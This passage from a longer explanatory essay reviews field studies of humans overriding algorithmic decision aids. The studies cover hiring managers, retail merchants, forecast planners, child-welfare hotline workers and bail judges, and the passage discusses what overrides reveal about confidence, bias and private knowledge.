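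If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Hoffman and colleagues therefore conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. However, they could not see job offers, so a manager who offered the job to every green applicant and was turned down would appear to have made exceptions. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to happen.

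They could partly fill in the missing outcomes because the same firm hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. The applicants who were eventually hired may have been the best of those passed over, which would exaggerate the managers' mistakes.

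Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. For 62,427 workers at six firms, the researchers had figures for output per hour, and these showed no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. Even so, the study cannot tell overconfidence from favoritism. In its model, a manager values each applicant as follows:

Value to the manager = (1 − *k*) × value to the firm + *k* × other qualities

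The "other qualities" can be things the manager likes for personal reasons, such as a shared hobby, or things the manager wrongly believes make a good worker. Hoffman and colleagues mention overconfidence as one source of such mistakes. A large *k* leads to the same bad hires in either case, but showing managers their past errors would help only those with mistaken beliefs.

### Merchants and the products they kept

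Retailers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by following the aid in some stores and the person in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such an experiment at a car parts retailer. The company's software flagged underperforming products for removal from stores, and merchants overrode about half of these decisions. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest, so the researchers could compare the two policies on the same product.

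The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for growth-stage products, whose sales are still building up, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. In most versions of the analysis, merchants gained roughly three times as much on a growing product as they lost on an older one. Since the overall effect was still negative, growing products must have been a small minority. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) links the gain on growing products to their limited sales history, which gives software little to learn from.

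A merchant doesn't need good self-knowledge to use this pattern. The company could let merchants override the software only on new products. The merchants evidently did not limit themselves to those, although they could presumably see how long each product had been on sale.

A later experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied 24 merchants who handled 17,476 products at a spare parts chain. The merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with using the algorithm without them.

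One possible reason is that merchants in the second experiment contributed what they knew about demand and left the algorithm to work out what to stock, whereas in the first they overruled the final decision. The software and the decisions also differed, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show which arrangement is better. In both, merchants helped most with growth-stage products. In the second experiment, their changes reduced the average squared error of forecasts for these products from 5.98 with the algorithm alone to 2.35, but barely affected it for established products, where it went from 2.26 to 2.25.

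### Do larger adjustments help more?

Few companies ask planners how sure they are when they change a forecast, but the size of the change is a rough sign of their confidence. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,400 is probably more confident than one who raises it to 1,020, although a planner may also be certain that sales will rise by 2%. If planners know when they are right, their large adjustments should do better than their small ones.

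*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) used records from four supply-chain companies to test whether planners improved software forecasts by changing them. The data included more than 60,000 forecasts (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*). The study compared the original and adjusted forecasts with what happened. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it.

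Large adjustments brought larger gains partly because a small change cannot improve a forecast by much. But large adjustments are also harder to get right, because an adjustment reduces the error only if the true figure is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. Moving from 1,000 to 1,020 helps if sales exceed 1,010, while moving to 1,400 helps only if they exceed 1,200. A small change in the right direction would therefore nearly always improve a forecast. Since small changes often did harm, planners must often have had the direction wrong. Their large changes probably reflected real knowledge, such as news of a coming promotion.

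The size of an adjustment was therefore some guide to whether it would help. Companies could use that guide by discarding small adjustments, much as Clara in the earlier example did better by overriding only when she felt surer. Fildes and Goodwin also concluded that the companies adjusted their forecasts too often.

Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. They interpret this as a general bias toward optimism. Planners might also raise forecasts on purpose because they fear empty shelves more than unsold stock, which would reflect their goals rather than a mistake. The way researchers measure errors could also contribute. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) shows that the peculiarities of demand data make many common measures unsuitable for judging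 such adjustments. For example, when errors are percentages of actual sales, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but the error has no limit when the forecast is too high.

Kesavan and colleagues derive a condition for when adjustments make forecasts less noisy. It is the counterpart, for numbers, of the earlier condition for yes-or-no overrides. The algorithm's error is its forecast minus true demand, and the adjustment is what the merchant adds to the forecast. Then:

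Change in error variance = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments and the algorithm's errors

Adjustments add variation of their own, so they reduce the total variation in forecast errors only if they cancel enough of the algorithm's errors. The covariance between the adjustments and those errors must be negative and, in size, more than half the variance of the adjustments. In the spare-parts experiment, the variance was 2,361 and the covariance −2,065, so the total changed by 2,361 − (2 × 2,065), or about −1,770. This ratio of covariance to variance means that for every 100 units merchants added to a forecast, demand was on average about 87 units higher than the algorithm had predicted. Adjustments break even at 50 units and are ideal at 100, so these merchants adjusted only slightly too much. A few very large adjustments may dominate these figures.

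The merchants also made larger adjustments where overriding raised profits. Among established products, they changed forecasts by an average of 16.7% for products with high profit margins and 12.9% for the others. Their changes raised profits on the high-margin products and had no detectable effect on the others. Across all products, the 10% with the highest margins accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, and merchants lowered profits on some low-margin groups. Besides confidence, motivation could also explain this pattern. Merchants have more reason to look carefully at a product that earns a lot, and Kesavan and colleagues treat high margins as a source of motivation.

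### When a fault made the scores wrong

A fault in a child-welfare system allowed researchers to see whether professionals notice an automated aid's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from government records. If the model scored a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or higher, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

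The county later discovered that the system had calculated some of the model's inputs incorrectly, often returning zero where it should have found something. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

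The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which could have revealed the fault. Someone who saw a long history of earlier reports, for example, might have doubted a low score. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* cites a similar result from a field experiment on restocking, where analysts were more likely to override an AI when it had made a mistake.

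People who ignore an aid will also agree with it less often when it is wrong, as the experiment with real and synthetic faces showed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so the workers as a group were not ignoring it. Some workers may still have ignored it, and they would have contributed to the pattern without detecting any errors. A consistent preference can have the same effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges tended to discount those that were too long, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly short ones for violent offenses. A judge who generally favored shorter sentences would do this without noticing any error.

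The child-welfare study also uses "wrong" more narrowly than the bail study. A score was wrong if the displayed value differed from what the model should have calculated, regardless of what happened to the child. The result therefore shows that workers overrode miscalculated scores more often than correctly calculated ones. This meets the weaker of the two conditions derived earlier, but it does not show whether the overrides did more good than harm.

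### One override, several explanations

When a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, the judge may be overconfident, have poor sensitivity, or have information that the algorithm lacks. Or the judge may agree that the defendant is low-risk but fear bad press if the prediction is wrong. The court's record is the same in all four cases. The judge's stated confidence, if the court had collected it, could help to distinguish them, as the table shows.

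| Explanation | What stated confidence would show over many cases |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Average confidence is higher than accuracy, but confident overrides still succeed more often than hesitant ones |
| Poor sensitivity | Confident overrides succeed no more often than hesitant ones |
| Useful private information | Confident overrides succeed more often than the algorithm's score would predict |
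| Different goals | The judge overrides even when their own estimate of the risk agrees with the algorithm's |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. The bail study comes closest to separating them without any record of how confident the judges were, because it holds the release rate constant, tests several goals and models how judges use private information. Even so, a judge who gives too much weight to a missing telephone number could be overconfident about that clue or could find it hard to tell which clues matter.

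Courts and companies could collect the missing information by asking decision makers, in a random sample of cases, to estimate a probability before they see the algorithm's recommendation. The question would have to be about the outcome, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested. If it asked only how sure a judge was of the decision, a judge who feared bad publicity could truthfully answer "very" while agreeing with the algorithm about the risk.
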